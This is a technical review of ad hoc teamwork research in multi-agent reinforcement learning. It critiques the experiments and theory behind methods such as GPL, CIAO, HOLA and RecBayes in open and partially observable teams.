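*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that GPL's split of the joint action value lacks a convincing explanation, and offers one based on coalitional affinity games. In such a game, each agent $j$ has an affinity $w_{jk}$ for each other agent $k$, the value $j$ gets from being in a team with $k$. Its preference for a team is the sum of its affinities for the other members. A team is stable if no group within it could make some of the group's members better off, and none of them worse off, by breaking away.

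In the ad hoc teamwork version, affinities depend on the state and the agents' actions. The learner cannot pick its team, but its actions can change how much the others gain from staying. If affinities are symmetric, maximising the sum of all agents' preferences makes the team stable. Wang and colleagues therefore use that sum as the learner's reward and show that its long-run value splits into individual and pairwise terms, as in GPL.

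The theory explains the form of the sum but not why agents leave in the experiments. There, teammates leave when their timers run out, however well the team is working. The theory also does not show that a game's actual reward has this form. For example, the reward for a lift that needs three agents still does not have it.

The theory leads to a modified version of GPL called CIAO, with these constraints:

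- **Pairwise terms are never negative.** This follows from requiring that every agent do at least as well in the team as alone.
- **Pairwise terms are symmetric.** The value for agents $j$ and $k$ has to be the same from either side. GPL's dot product already ensures this.
- **Single-agent terms match.** CIAO has two versions. CIAO-C joins every pair of agents, as GPL does, and pushes the learner's single-agent term towards each teammate's. CIAO-S uses a star graph, which joins the learner to each teammate but no teammates to each other, and pushes the learner's term towards the sum of theirs. Both add the squared difference to the value loss.
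- **Single-agent terms are never negative.** Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis rather than a result of the theory.

If the matching condition held exactly for every combination of actions, each single-agent term would be the same for all actions. The pairwise terms would then contain all the learner's information about which action is better. The star graph leaves out only terms between teammates, which cancel when the learner compares its own actions. Leaving them out can still change the learner's choices, because the remaining terms have to account for the whole return during training.

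The total is never negative because none of its terms are. For games with penalties, Wang and colleagues propose adding a constant to the reward, and they write that this does not change the goal. That is true in Wolfpack, where every episode lasts 200 steps, but if a game can end early, a constant bonus at every step rewards the learner for making it last longer.

### What the CIAO experiments found

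Wang and colleagues compared CIAO with GPL in foraging and Wolfpack. They trained with at most three agents and tested with up to five and up to nine, using five training runs per method. CIAO-C received more reward than GPL in most of these tests. CIAO-S tended to do better in smaller teams and CIAO-C in larger ones. CIAO-S also did better when some or all of the teammate types in the test were new. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

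The experiments give less support to the individual constraints. Forcing the pairwise terms to be negative reduced returns in the main tests, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation of the theory. But a network that has to produce positive returns from negative pairwise terms is at an obvious disadvantage. A fairer test would leave these terms unrestricted and keep the rest of CIAO the same, but none of the reported variants does this. GPL leaves them unrestricted but also lacks CIAO's other constraints.

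Some results contradicted the theory. When Wang and colleagues removed the one foraging teammate trained by reinforcement learning, non-negative pairwise terms no longer had the expected advantage in CIAO-C, either with up to three agents or with up to five. The matching condition did not help consistently in foraging either. Wang and colleagues did not test FortAttack, where GPL had learned negative pairwise values for a guard within an attacker's shooting range.

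### What the theory assumes about teammates

The theory assumes that each type has a fixed policy and that the learner's actions can influence what teammates do. Both can hold because a fixed policy can respond to the situation. The star graph also requires that teammates do not adapt to other agents, but several of the test teammates clearly respond to one another. One foraging type follows the highest-level agent it can see, and some Wolfpack hunters wait until another hunter is near the prey.

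Another assumption is that, given the current state and team, past types and actions give no information about current types. A teammate's earlier behaviour would then help identify its type only if the state recorded that behaviour, and there would be little reason to keep a memory for each agent. This assumption conflicts with the experiments, in which teammates keep their types from entry to exit, and with CIAO's method, which infers those types using GPL's recurrent network.

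The equation that CIAO solves also excludes arrivals. It holds only if every agent present at the next step is already on the team, because the theory gives an absent agent a value of zero, while an agent about to join should have a positive value. *Shapley Machine* (2025), which applies another idea from cooperative game theory to teams with several controlled agents, says the theory has rigorous convergence proofs for open teams, but those proofs cover only departures.

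In practice, CIAO still trains on steps where a teammate arrives. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that such steps are a small share of the total, and a version that discarded them did about as well in teams of up to five. Anticipating arrivals therefore seems to matter little in these two games. A harder test would be a task in which the learner should wait beside a heavy object for a third lifter, because without arrival steps the learner would never learn that waiting can help.

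## How much do agents lose when the team changes?

A changing team can lower a learner's return in two ways. The task may be harder in itself, because the learner has to keep working out what new teammates will do. The learner may also be unprepared, if it trained only with teams that stayed the same. Telling the two apart takes four measurements. Let $J_{xy}$ be the average return after training in setting $x$ and testing in setting $y$, where $c$ means closed teams and $o$ means open ones. Then

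$$J_{cc} - J_{co} = (J_{cc} - J_{oo}) + (J_{oo} - J_{co}).$$

The left side is how much a learner trained in closed teams loses when its team starts to change. The first bracket is the loss that remains even if the learner trains in open teams, and the second is the loss that such training prevents. All four measurements would have to use the same game, teammate types and mix of team sizes.

The founding experiments on open teams measure only $J_{oo}$. In 2021 Rahman and colleagues compared eight methods, including two versions of Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), which predicts each teammate's next action and uses the predictions to average joint action values. Every method trained and played in open teams, so the results show which methods do well when teams change, but not how much any of them would gain if the team stayed the same.

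### Foraging, Wolfpack and FortAttack

In foraging, each episode had three objects with random levels from 1 to 3, so the learner could earn at most 6 per episode on average.

Wolfpack takes place on a 10 by 10 grid, where the prey use a neural network that learned to escape from trained hunters. At least two hunters must stand next to a prey to capture it, and each receives a reward of twice the pack's size, which is 4 for a pair and 6 for a group of three. A lone hunter next to a prey loses 0.5. Captured prey reappear, so the hunt continues until the episode ends.

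In FortAttack, the learner is one of the guards. Every agent can move, turn and shoot opponents inside a triangular area in front of it. The learner gains 3 for shooting an attacker and loses 3 if an attacker shoots it. It gains 10 if the guards hold the fort for 200 steps and loses 10 if an attacker gets in. It also loses 0.1 for each shot it fires. The 2023 paper by Rahman and colleagues lists much smaller rewards and a limit of 100 steps, but repeats the same test returns. With those rewards, GPL's return of 14.20 would require about 44 hits in 100 steps, so the returns almost certainly come from the 2021 rules.

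Foraging and Wolfpack each had nine types of teammate, most of which followed hand-written rules. Some Wolfpack hunters run straight at the nearest prey, and one type moves at random. In FortAttack, some guards fire constantly wherever the attackers are, and others spread out and shoot only when they can hit something. To check that the types in foraging and Wolfpack require different responses, Rahman and colleagues trained learners with a single teammate. Even a learner that practised with all the types did not reach the best performance with every type.

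The experiments trained each method eight times from different random starting points, for 6.4 million steps in foraging and Wolfpack and 16 million in FortAttack. Teams were limited to three agents in training and five in the tests. In FortAttack these limits applied to each side, so a test could involve up to ten agents.

### Returns in larger teams

All the learners in the table except MADDPG use the same kind of recurrent network to summarise each agent's behaviour. Padded Q-learning puts the summaries into fixed input slots and directly estimates the value of the learner's own actions. The graph network also estimates these values directly from the summaries, but it doesn't need fixed slots. Two further versions also receive the teammates' predicted actions. MADDPG trains a team together, and one agent from that team then takes the learner's place. The figures are mean test returns with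 95% confidence bounds.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, Q-learning | 2.32 ± 0.22 | 36.36 ± 1.71 | 14.20 ± 2.42 |
| GPL, soft policy iteration | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 37.61 ± 1.69 | 16.82 ± 1.92 |
| Padded Q-learning | 1.41 ± 0.14 | 20.57 ± 1.95 | −3.51 ± 0.60 |
| Padded Q-learning with predictions | 1.22 ± 0.29 | 14.24 ± 2.65 | −3.51 ± 1.51 |
| Graph network | 2.07 ± 0.13 | 8.88 ± 1.57 | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
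| Graph network with predictions | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 30.87 ± 0.95 | 8.12 ± 0.74 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 19.20 ± 2.22 | −4.83 ± 1.24 |

The two versions of GPL differ only in how they train and pick actions. One always takes the action with the highest estimated value, while the other chooses at random, with better actions more likely. These two had the highest average returns in every game.

### What each comparison isolates

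Padded Q-learning and the plain graph network differ in how they take in a changing number of agents. In foraging, the two had similar returns in training, but the graph network did clearly better in larger teams, which is good evidence that it copes better with extra teammates. It also did better in FortAttack, where padded Q-learning earned about what a guard gets for missing five shots and then being shot by an attacker. But in Wolfpack, the graph network scored 8.88 and padded Q-learning 20.57. Rahman and colleagues conclude that graph networks are important for coping with different open processes, but do not explain the Wolfpack result. The graph network may have learned habits that work only in small packs, since the test used the version of each method that did best in training.

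Adding predictions of teammates' actions as inputs had no consistent effect. It did not help padded Q-learning in any game. It lowered the graph network's return in foraging and more than tripled it in Wolfpack, while in FortAttack the confidence bounds overlap. Rahman and colleagues (2023) conclude from the training returns that these predictions do not help unless the learner combines them with joint action values, but the Wolfpack test result is a large exception.

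The best evidence for what GPL adds is its comparison with the graph network that receives predictions. Both use a graph network and a model of the teammates. GPL also learns joint action values and weights them by the predictions, whereas the baseline has to learn how to use the predictions. Trained with Q-learning, GPL scored 2.32 against the baseline's 1.80 in foraging, 36.36 against 30.87 in Wolfpack and 14.20 against 8.12 in FortAttack. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning joint values and how much from the weighting, because GPL does both.

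In foraging, GPL's lead over the plain graph network is small. GPL's Q-learning version was ahead by 0.25, with overlapping bounds, and only its other version was significantly better. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained the learners in teams of two. GPL again did best in Wolfpack and FortAttack, but in foraging it was not significantly better than either graph network.

The choice of settings may also have affected the gaps. For foraging and Wolfpack, the researchers chose network sizes and training settings that suited padded Q-learning, then used similar ones for every method, which makes GPL's lead there more convincing. In FortAttack, padded Q-learning did not learn with any settings they tried, so they tuned for GPL instead. They never tuned settings specifically for the graph networks, which might otherwise have come closer to GPL.

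### Why GPL did well in FortAttack

GPL's shooting accuracy in FortAttack rose faster and ended higher than that of the four other Q-learning methods. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to GPL's ability to learn from other guards' shots. Agents trained with the other methods have to hit attackers themselves to learn the value of shooting, which they rarely manage early in training against trained opponents.

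As further support, they show that the other methods did not assign higher values to situations in which some guard had an attacker in range. This is weak evidence, because an attacker in range is often close enough to shoot back or run for the fort, so a lower value may be correct. These values also aren't comparable to the figure they report for GPL, which is the value of the shot itself rather than of the whole situation.

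GPL also outperformed the other methods in two separate experiments where every guard had the same fixed type. Its advantage in FortAttack therefore does not depend on telling different types of guard apart. The advantage may come more from faster learning than from adapting to unfamiliar teammates.

### Joint training did not always suit the partners it trained with

MADDPG assumes a fixed number of agents. DGN, a joint-training method that uses a graph network, was built for open teams but did even worse, scoring 0.64 in foraging, 2.18 in Wolfpack and −5.98 in FortAttack. Rahman and colleagues attribute these results to the unfamiliar teammates, an explanation that fits what happened in teams of up to three.

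In the larger test teams, though, MADDPG did worse with its own training partners than with strangers in two of the three games. It scored −1.15 with training partners and 19.20 with strangers in Wolfpack, and 0.64 and 0.91 in foraging. Unfamiliar conventions can't explain that. MADDPG's agents may have been poor hunters who gained from joining better ones, or they may have failed to cope with the larger team. Its low scores in the table therefore don't isolate the effect of playing with strangers.

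### What the larger teams tested

The tests changed only the limit on team size. Teammates came from the same types as in training, and in foraging and Wolfpack they stayed and waited for the same lengths of time. A high score therefore shows that a learner can handle more teammates of familiar types, but not whether it can handle new ones. Five was the maximum team size, so after departures a team could be as small as in training, and the table averages over large and small teams.

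Comparing each method's test return with its training return would not measure the loss from a larger team either, because the rewards depend on team size. In Wolfpack, a return of 36 could come from nine captures in pairs or from between four and five captures in packs of four, ignoring penalties. In foraging, extra teammates may instead lower the learner's return by collecting objects without it, even if the team clears the grid faster. The methods can still be compared with one another, since they were all tested under the same rules.

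### HOLA: training for difficult partners

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing closed and open teams. It tested a method called HOLA (Hypergraphic Open-ended Learning Algorithm) with drones and four-legged robots. The robots chase two evaders that move twice as fast as the robots do, so they have to work together to trap them.

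HOLA does not predict what each teammate will do. It tries to produce a policy that works with almost anyone, by choosing whom the policy trains with:

1. Train a starting population of policies, with a bonus for variety.
2. Add a new policy, try it in groups of different sizes drawn from the population, and record each group's average return in several obstacle layouts.
3. Use these returns to calculate how much each policy contributes to its groups.
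4. Train the next policy mostly with the partners that contribute least, until it ranks among the partners with whom the others do best. Then return to step 2.

The groups and their returns form a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two nodes. The contribution in step 3 is a Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For HOLA, this amounts to splitting each group's return equally among its members and adding up each policy's shares. The new policy trains with each partner with a probability inversely proportional to that partner's total. If three partners have totals of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

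HOLA prepares its learners for teams of different sizes by varying both the number of policies in training and the size of the team. Its objective also allows team membership to change during an episode.

### Fixed and open teams of robots

The test partners came from a pool of four policies. One chases the nearest evader by a simple rule, and another follows rules inspired by group hunting. The other two are trained policies that differ only in their random starting point, although Li and colleagues say each policy in the pool came from a distinct algorithm. Teams whose members all used the same policy caught one evader in 62% to 98% of episodes, so the pool, though small, ranges from mediocre to very good.

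In the fixed-team protocol, three drones chased two evaders and the team stayed the same throughout each episode. With five obstacles in the arena, HOLA caught both evaders in 82% of episodes. Fictitious co-play, which trains a learner with a population of previously trained agents, came second with 72%. MAPPO, which trains a team together using shared information, reached at most 40%. HOLA had a collision rate of 13.67%, compared with 22.67% for population-based training, in which several agents learn by playing with one another.

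With randomly placed obstacles, HOLA's lead almost disappeared. It succeeded in 44% of episodes, against 42.67% for population-based training, 40% for self-play (training with copies of oneself) and 35.33% for MAPPO. Each method ran for 150 episodes, so HOLA succeeded in two more episodes than population-based training. Both had a collision rate of 54.67%.

In the open-team protocol, pursuers joined and left during episodes. HOLA's drones had a capture rate of about 73% in a familiar layout with one obstacle and 85% in unfamiliar layouts with three. Self-play reached 60% and 73%, and population-based training stayed below 40% in both. In the unfamiliar layouts, collision rates were about 14% for HOLA, 24% for self-play and 44% for population-based training. Li and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layouts were easier because extra obstacles give the pursuers more places to corner an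 evader.

The four-legged robots did worse. HOLA's capture rates were 57.2% in the familiar layout and 62.6% in the unfamiliar ones. MAPPO was 6 to 10 percentage points behind, while self-play and population-based training were below 35% in the familiar layout. MAPPO had slightly fewer collisions than HOLA in the unfamiliar layouts (31.8% versus 33.0%).

### Did the comparison isolate openness?

Comparing the two protocols on the drones does not isolate the effect of adapting to a variable team size, although Li and colleagues write that it does. The protocols differ in too many other ways, as the table of HOLA's drone tests shows.

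| | Fixed team, standard layout | Fixed team, random layouts | Open team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuers | 3 | 3 | Varies |
| Obstacles | 5 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 3 |
| Measure | Success rate | Success rate | Capture rate |
| HOLA's result | 82% | 44% | 73% (1 obstacle), 85% (3 obstacles) |

The apparent effect of openness depends on which columns one compares. The success rate is 9 points lower in the open test with one obstacle than in the standard fixed test, but 3 points higher in the open test with three obstacles. If random layouts are the starting point, the gain is 41 points. A changing team is unlikely to nearly double the success rate, so most of that gain must come from something else.

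The layout is one likely cause. In *AT-Drone*, the same group (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already tested a later version of its 2024 drone method in teams of constant size. With four pursuers, two evaders and partners that chase the nearest evader, the method's collision rate was 19.20% with one obstacle and 49.86% with five. With partners trained by self-play, it fell from 32.00% with one obstacle to 25.20% with five. Changing the number of obstacles can thus shift the collision rate by more than 30 percentage points without any change in the team, and the direction depends on the partners.

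The measures may differ too. A fixed-team episode counts as a success only if the pursuers catch both evaders. Li and colleagues do not define the capture rate in the open test. If it is the share of evaders caught, a team that catches only one of the two in every episode would have a capture rate of 50% and a success rate of zero.

The two tests probably used different learners as well. HOLA's fixed-team results with five obstacles match those in *HOLA-Drone* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), including the mean episode length of 663.72 steps. The results for fictitious co-play also match. The 2024 method used groups of a single size, whereas the 2026 version trains with several sizes. If the fixed-team figures do come from the 2024 experiments, the comparison reflects a change in the training as well as a change in the test.

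The layouts support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues state that the fixed-team learners trained with five obstacles, but the familiar layout in the open test has only one.

The reuse of the 2024 results also weakens a claim about HOLA's design. Performance fell on every measure when partners were chosen by mean return instead of Shapley value, and this drop was taken as support for the hypergraph. But if all groups are the same size and every policy appears in equally many, a policy's Shapley value is proportional to its mean return, so both rules pick partners with the same probabilities. The drop would have to come from uneven sampling of groups or from chance.

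### Were the other methods prepared for open teams?

HOLA trains with varying team sizes, but Li and colleagues do not say whether MAPPO, self-play and population-based training did too. If these methods always trained with three pursuers, HOLA's lead in the open test could come entirely from its more varied training, and MAPPO trained with varied teams might do just as well. If they also trained with varying teams, the lead more likely reflects HOLA's way of choosing partners. Either way, the lead does not measure how much performance agents lose when the team changes, which would require testing the same method with and without team changes.

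MAPPO's results suggest that its gap to HOLA depends more on the layout than on whether the team changes. It was at least 42 points behind HOLA in the standard fixed-team test, but only about 9 points behind in the fixed-team test with random layouts and 6 to 10 points behind in the open-team test with four-legged robots. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO's poor fixed-team result to training under fixed team configurations, but a method held back by such training should fall further behind when the team changes. They later credit its centralised training for its good result in open teams. The comparison between the standard fixed-team test and the open-team test is rough because the robots differ.

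Another reason the two protocols may differ less than they appear to is that the learner already gets some practice with disappearing teammates in a fixed team. A pursuer can detect others only within 2 metres, and the drone arena measures 3.6 by 5 metres, so a teammate can move out of range and come back.

### The hardware trials

Li and colleagues also ran the trained policies on small Crazyflie drones and four-legged L1 robots, with no further training. Both kinds of robot coordinated with unfamiliar partners in new layouts, which shows that the policies can cope with the differences between simulation and real flight or walking.

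However, the robots did not have to find one another, because motion-capture cameras tracked them, with 12 for the drones and 50 for the four-legged robots. A central planner received all the positions, ran the learned policy and sent commands about ten times a second. In a disaster zone, a robot would have to detect with its own sensors that a teammate had left, and it might also lose radio contact. Li and colleagues give lost communication as one reason for studying open teams, but the trials relied on a working link throughout.

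They report no success rates or number of trials for the physical robots, so readers can't tell how much performance the policies lost outside the simulator. The scale was also small. Li and colleagues, who described their similar drone set-up in 2025, said it was limited to four pursuers and two evaders and warned that it may not handle complex perception tasks.

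## What can the learner do when it cannot see all its teammates?

A robot without overhead cameras can lose sight of a teammate that is still on the team. Unless the team is closed, the learner then has to work out whether the teammate has left or is only out of view. New teammates can also arrive out of view, and one may change the learner's reward before the learner knows it is there.

Rahman and colleagues designed a game around this problem for their 2023 paper. Two agents have to stand on two destination cells of a 12 by 12 grid at the same time. The learner earns 1 when this happens, but loses 0.2 if it reaches a destination while no teammate is on the other. The destinations are often far apart, and the learner sees only a 5 by 5 square around itself. If a teammate is on the far destination with probability $q$, stepping onto the near one earns

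$$q - 0.2(1-q)$$

on average, which is positive when $q$ is above 1/6.

Suppose the learner has one possible teammate and cannot see it. The learner assigns probability 0.3 to the teammate being on the far destination, 0.4 to it wandering elsewhere and 0.3 to it having left. A wandering teammate would have come into view with probability 0.5, but the learner still sees nobody. By Bayes' rule, the three probabilities become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Seeing nobody makes it more likely that the teammate has left, but also that it is on the far destination. The expected reward for stepping onto the near destination therefore rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

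Some recent methods do not address this problem. *PADiff* (2025), for example, assumes that the learner sees the whole state and lists this assumption among its limitations.

### The partially observable open game

Rahman and colleagues define the partially observable open stochastic Bayesian game by adding two components to the open game. One is a finite set $\Omega$ of observations that the learner can receive. The other is a function $O(o \mid s, N_t)$, which gives the probability of each observation in state $s$ when the agents in $N_t$ are present. The learner's history is now

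$$H_t = (o_0, a^i_0, o_1, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The learner's history doesn't contain the states, the teammates' actions or the rewards. Unless the designer includes rewards in the observations, the learner cannot treat an unexpectedly high reward as evidence that a hidden teammate helped. The optimal policy still maximizes expected return for every history, but the expectation now also covers all the states and teams that could have produced that history.

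The game treats what a teammate can see as part of that teammate's type, with no separate observation function for teammates, because robots from different factories may carry different sensors and the learner does not know which ones a teammate has. The 2026 model of Wang and colleagues instead gives every agent its own observation function as a component of the game.

If teammate $j$ reacts only to what it sees at the moment, its sensors and its decision rule combine into one policy:

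$$\pi(a_j \mid s, \theta_j) = \sum_{o} O_j(o \mid s)\, \mu_j(a_j \mid o)$$

Here $O_j$ describes the teammate's sensors and $\mu_j$ its rule for acting on an observation. The learner needs to predict only the resulting action, but it can still go wrong if it confuses poor sight with unwillingness to help. In foraging, a teammate that walks past a heavy object may be solitary, or it may be cooperative but short-sighted. If the learner mistakes a short-sighted teammate for a solitary one, it will not expect help even when the object is right beside that teammate.

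### Three ways to keep a belief

Let $e$ record which of the possible agents are present. The learner's belief $b_t$ covers the agents present, the state and the types, and Bayes' rule updates it as follows:

$$b_t(e',s',\theta') \propto p(o_t \mid e',s') \sum_{e,s,\theta} b_{t-1}(e,s,\theta) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_{-i} \mid e,s,\theta)\, P(e',s',\theta' \mid e,s,\theta,a)$$

The sums account for what the teammates may have done and how the team and the state may have changed. The first factor then reduces the weight of any possibility that fits badly with the new observation. Computing this exactly is rarely feasible. In the destination game, at least 119 of the 144 cells are out of view, so two hidden teammates can occupy them in about 14,000 ways, not counting differences in their types.

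Rahman and colleagues tried three approximations, combining each with Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), their method that predicts teammates' actions and averages joint action values. All three need a list of every agent that could appear. At each step, the input has a row for each agent on the list, with its identity number, its features and whether it is in view. The features are set to zero for any agent out of view, whether it is hidden or absent. During training, the networks also receive the true state and the visible teammates' actions. After training, the learner has only its own observations and actions.

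A particle filter stores a set of complete guesses, called particles. Each particle contains a flag for every possible agent (present or absent), the agent's last action, vectors for its state and type, and a weight for the whole guess. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with high weights.
2. In each particle, sample what the teammates just did, then which agents are present and their new states. Networks that receive the latest observation make these guesses.
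3. Update the type vectors with a recurrent network.
4. Compute a new weight from how well the particle explains the observation.

The weight also includes a correction, because the networks in step 2 have already used the observation. If a network without the observation would assign a guess a probability of 0.2 and the network with it assigns 0.8, the correction divides the weight by four. Particles can contain different teams, so one may have two teammates and another three. To sample a team, the network goes through the list agent by agent, taking its earlier choices into account. The learner computes the value of each action in every particle, then takes the weighted average across particles.

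An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short vector, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Here the encoder is a recurrent network that keeps one vector for each possible teammate and updates it at every step. It is trained so that these vectors can be used to rebuild the observation and the true state and to predict teammates' actions. Each vector has to represent a teammate's presence, position and behaviour, with no separate flag for presence. GPL normally deletes a teammate's vector when the teammate leaves, but here the learner may not see the teammate leave, so the encoder has to learn when old information no longer applies.

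The autoencoder produces a single estimate. If a hidden teammate is equally likely to be in either of two corners, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them. A particle filter could represent both possibilities by putting half its particles in each corner.

At each step, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The learner draws several vectors from this distribution, computes action values for each and averages them. The published formula weights each sampled vector by its probability density, which counts likelihood twice because likely vectors are already drawn more often. With many samples, the result is the average under a normal distribution with half the variance, so the learner acts as if it were more certain than the encoder's output indicates.

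### Returns with a limited view

Rahman and colleagues tested the methods in the destination game, in foraging on a 12 by 12 grid with the same 5 by 5 view, and in Wolfpack, where the learner saw only agents and prey within three steps. Teams changed as in their earlier experiments, with at most three agents in training and five in testing.

One baseline for the belief methods was plain GPL, which treated each observation as the full state. It therefore treated a teammate that had walked out of view as one that had left the team. The other two baselines did not model teammates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had no memory of past observations. Deep variational reinforcement learning (DVRL) used a particle filter designed for a single agent.

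In the larger teams, hidden teammates mattered most in the destination game, where the autoencoder averaged 0.96 and the variational autoencoder 0.64, against 0.10 for plain GPL and 0.02 for GPL with ten particles. The gaps were proportionally smaller in Wolfpack: the variational autoencoder scored 27.36, the autoencoder 25.62, plain GPL 23.18 and GPL with ten particles 19.67. In foraging, plain GPL scored 1.03, slightly more than either autoencoder, but the confidence bounds overlapped.

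The rules of the games help explain this pattern. In foraging and Wolfpack, agents have to stand next to the object or prey they are collecting or capturing, so any teammate helping the learner is at most two steps away and in view. Hidden teammates affect where the learner should go next, but not the reward for the capture in front of it. In the destination game, the teammate that determines whether the reward is 1 or −0.2 is usually out of sight.

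Particles may still be suitable despite the particle method's poor result. DVRL also used ten particles, and both baselines without teammate models scored above 0.4 in the destination game. Rahman and colleagues suggest that their particle method needs more experience and more particles because it has so many networks to train. Going from one particle to five raised its Wolfpack score from 14.73 to 19.06, but going from five to ten added only 0.61, well within the confidence bounds.

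The comparison between the autoencoders and plain GPL is also confounded, because plain GPL never received the true state in training. Rahman and colleagues write that methods trained to reconstruct the state will certainly represent it better for decision-making. But the particle method was also trained this way and still scored close to zero in the destination game. Training the autoencoder without the true state would show how much that extra information contributed.

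### Unseen teammates

In another test, Rahman and colleagues used PPO to train eight new teammates that could see the full state, then added them to the existing pool. The table shows mean returns with 95% confidence bounds.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Destination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, variational autoencoder | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 23.32 ± 3.48 | 0.17 ± 0.15 |
| GPL, autoencoder | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 23.78 ± 1.69 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
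| Plain GPL | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 21.28 ± 1.58 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| GPL, ten particles | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 18.12 ± 2.38 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| DVRL | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 19.29 ± 0.96 | −0.11 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 18.43 ± 0.89 | −0.24 ± 0.12 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the learner needs to infer types and predict actions to work with unfamiliar teammates. The foraging results support this, since every version of GPL did far better than the two methods without teammate models. Those two methods scored about 1 in foraging with familiar types, but their scores collapsed with unfamiliar ones. The collapse was so complete that something else may also have gone wrong, because a learner can collect light objects without help. In Wolfpack, the same two methods lost less than two points and stayed ahead of the particle method.

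The autoencoders' advantage over plain GPL is less certain here, because the confidence bounds overlap in all three games. Rahman and colleagues write that both autoencoders still achieve high returns in every game, but in the destination game the autoencoder's return fell from 0.96 to 0.24. The new teammates may have been worse at that game, so the drop cannot be attributed to the learner without an estimate of the best return possible with them. The pool also still contained the familiar types, so the scores average over old and new teammates.

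### Knowing who is there and knowing what they are doing

Rahman and colleagues examined what each belief contained by running the networks on a recorded episode from each game and comparing their estimates with the truth. The particle methods were the most accurate about which agents existed, but much worse than the others at predicting teammates' actions. The autoencoder, the variational autoencoder and plain GPL all predicted actions well. In the destination game, the autoencoder also reconstructed the state significantly better than any other method, which fits its high return there.

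Accuracy about teammates' actions was the best guide to returns in training, and accuracy about their existence was the poorest. This makes sense in the destination game, where knowing that a teammate is somewhere in the 119 hidden cells is of little use unless the learner also knows whether it is close to the other destination. Particles may have done better on existence because there were fewer possibilities to cover. Four possible teammates can be present or absent in only 16 combinations, and ten particles can cover these far better than thousands of combinations of positions.

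The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only one episode per game. The confidence bounds come from repeated runs on that episode, so they don't show how much the results would vary between episodes. The episode was recorded using the policy with the highest training return, which may have favoured methods that had seen similar situations in training. Knowing whether an unseen teammate exists could also matter more in other tasks. For example, a learner deciding whether to wait beside an object that needs three lifters has to know whether a third agent is on the grid.

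### RecBayes: recognising a team from observations alone

Training with the true state is impossible if nobody can record it. Gu and colleagues, in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability*, had trained a learner to infer features of its teammates' behaviour from its own observations, but their method also uses states and teammates' actions in training. In 2023, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues avoided the need for this data by updating beliefs with probability tables written by experts. Their largest environment had 4,831 states, and computing a best response could take 12 hours.

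*RecBayes* replaces the tables with a neural network that estimates the current combination of team and task. To train it, Ribeiro and colleagues let the learner practise with each known combination and store only the learner's observations and actions, labelled with the combination. They object that Rahman and colleagues' learner relies on teammates' actions to identify teammates, though it does so only during training.

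The tests used foraging and a predator-prey game on 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 grids, with a 5 by 5 view. Teams followed one of three strategies, such as heading for the nearest target. A task specified the side from which each agent had to approach the target. In each trial, the learner replaced a random team member and stayed until the task was finished.

In foraging on the larger grid, when the learner knew neither the team nor the task, its team needed 35 to 37 steps on average, depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The original team needed 10, and a team with a randomly acting member needed 339. Ribeiro and colleagues rescale these results so that the random member scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1. On this scale, *RecBayes* scores 0.92, which they count as near-optimal, although its team took about three and a half times as long as the original. Learners that were told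 the team and task needed 19 to 27 steps, so not knowing them explains only part of the delay.

*RecBayes* does not need to see states or teammates' actions, but it keeps most of the closed-team assumptions. The team and the task stay the same for the whole episode. The input has a separate layer for each of the other agents, so it cannot represent an extra one. If a teammate left halfway through, no label would describe the remaining team, and the network would not have been trained on episodes in which a label stops being correct.

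## How quickly can the learner adapt to a new or changed teammate?

A learner's belief about a teammate can become outdated when another agent replaces the teammate or when the teammate changes its policy. The resulting loss in performance depends mostly on whether the learner detects the change.

In the fully observable games of Rahman and colleagues, the learner sees every arrival and can start again from its prior. It loses little by doing so if the types behave differently. Suppose two types are equally common. At every choice, the "nearest" type heads for the nearest object with probability 0.9 and for the heaviest with probability 0.1, and the "heaviest" type does the reverse. A single typical move raises the learner's belief in the newcomer's true type from 0.5 to 0.9.

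The learner may miss a change in a teammate if the replacement happens out of view, if the new agent looks just like the old one, or if the same teammate switches policy.

### An unnoticed replacement

Suppose the learner has watched a teammate head for the nearest object ten times in a row. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the "nearest" type by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds are now $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Then an agent of the "heaviest" type replaces the teammate without the learner being told.

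Each move to the heaviest object divides the odds by 9, so plain Bayesian updating needs ten such moves to return to even odds. It usually takes longer, 12.5 steps on average, because the new agent still heads for the nearest object one time in ten. The delay also grows with the time spent with the old teammate, since a hundred consistent observations take a hundred contrary ones to undo. PLASTIC's gentler update would not shorten the delay. With $\eta = 0.5$, each observation changes the odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, but the factor is the same in both directions, so ten observations still take ten contrary ones to undo.

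The delay comes from assuming that the teammate never changes. The learner can instead allow a 5% chance at each step that a new agent has replaced the teammate, with both types equally likely. Before each observation, it adjusts its belief $b$ in the "nearest" type to

$$b^- = 0.95\,b + 0.05 \times 0.5,$$

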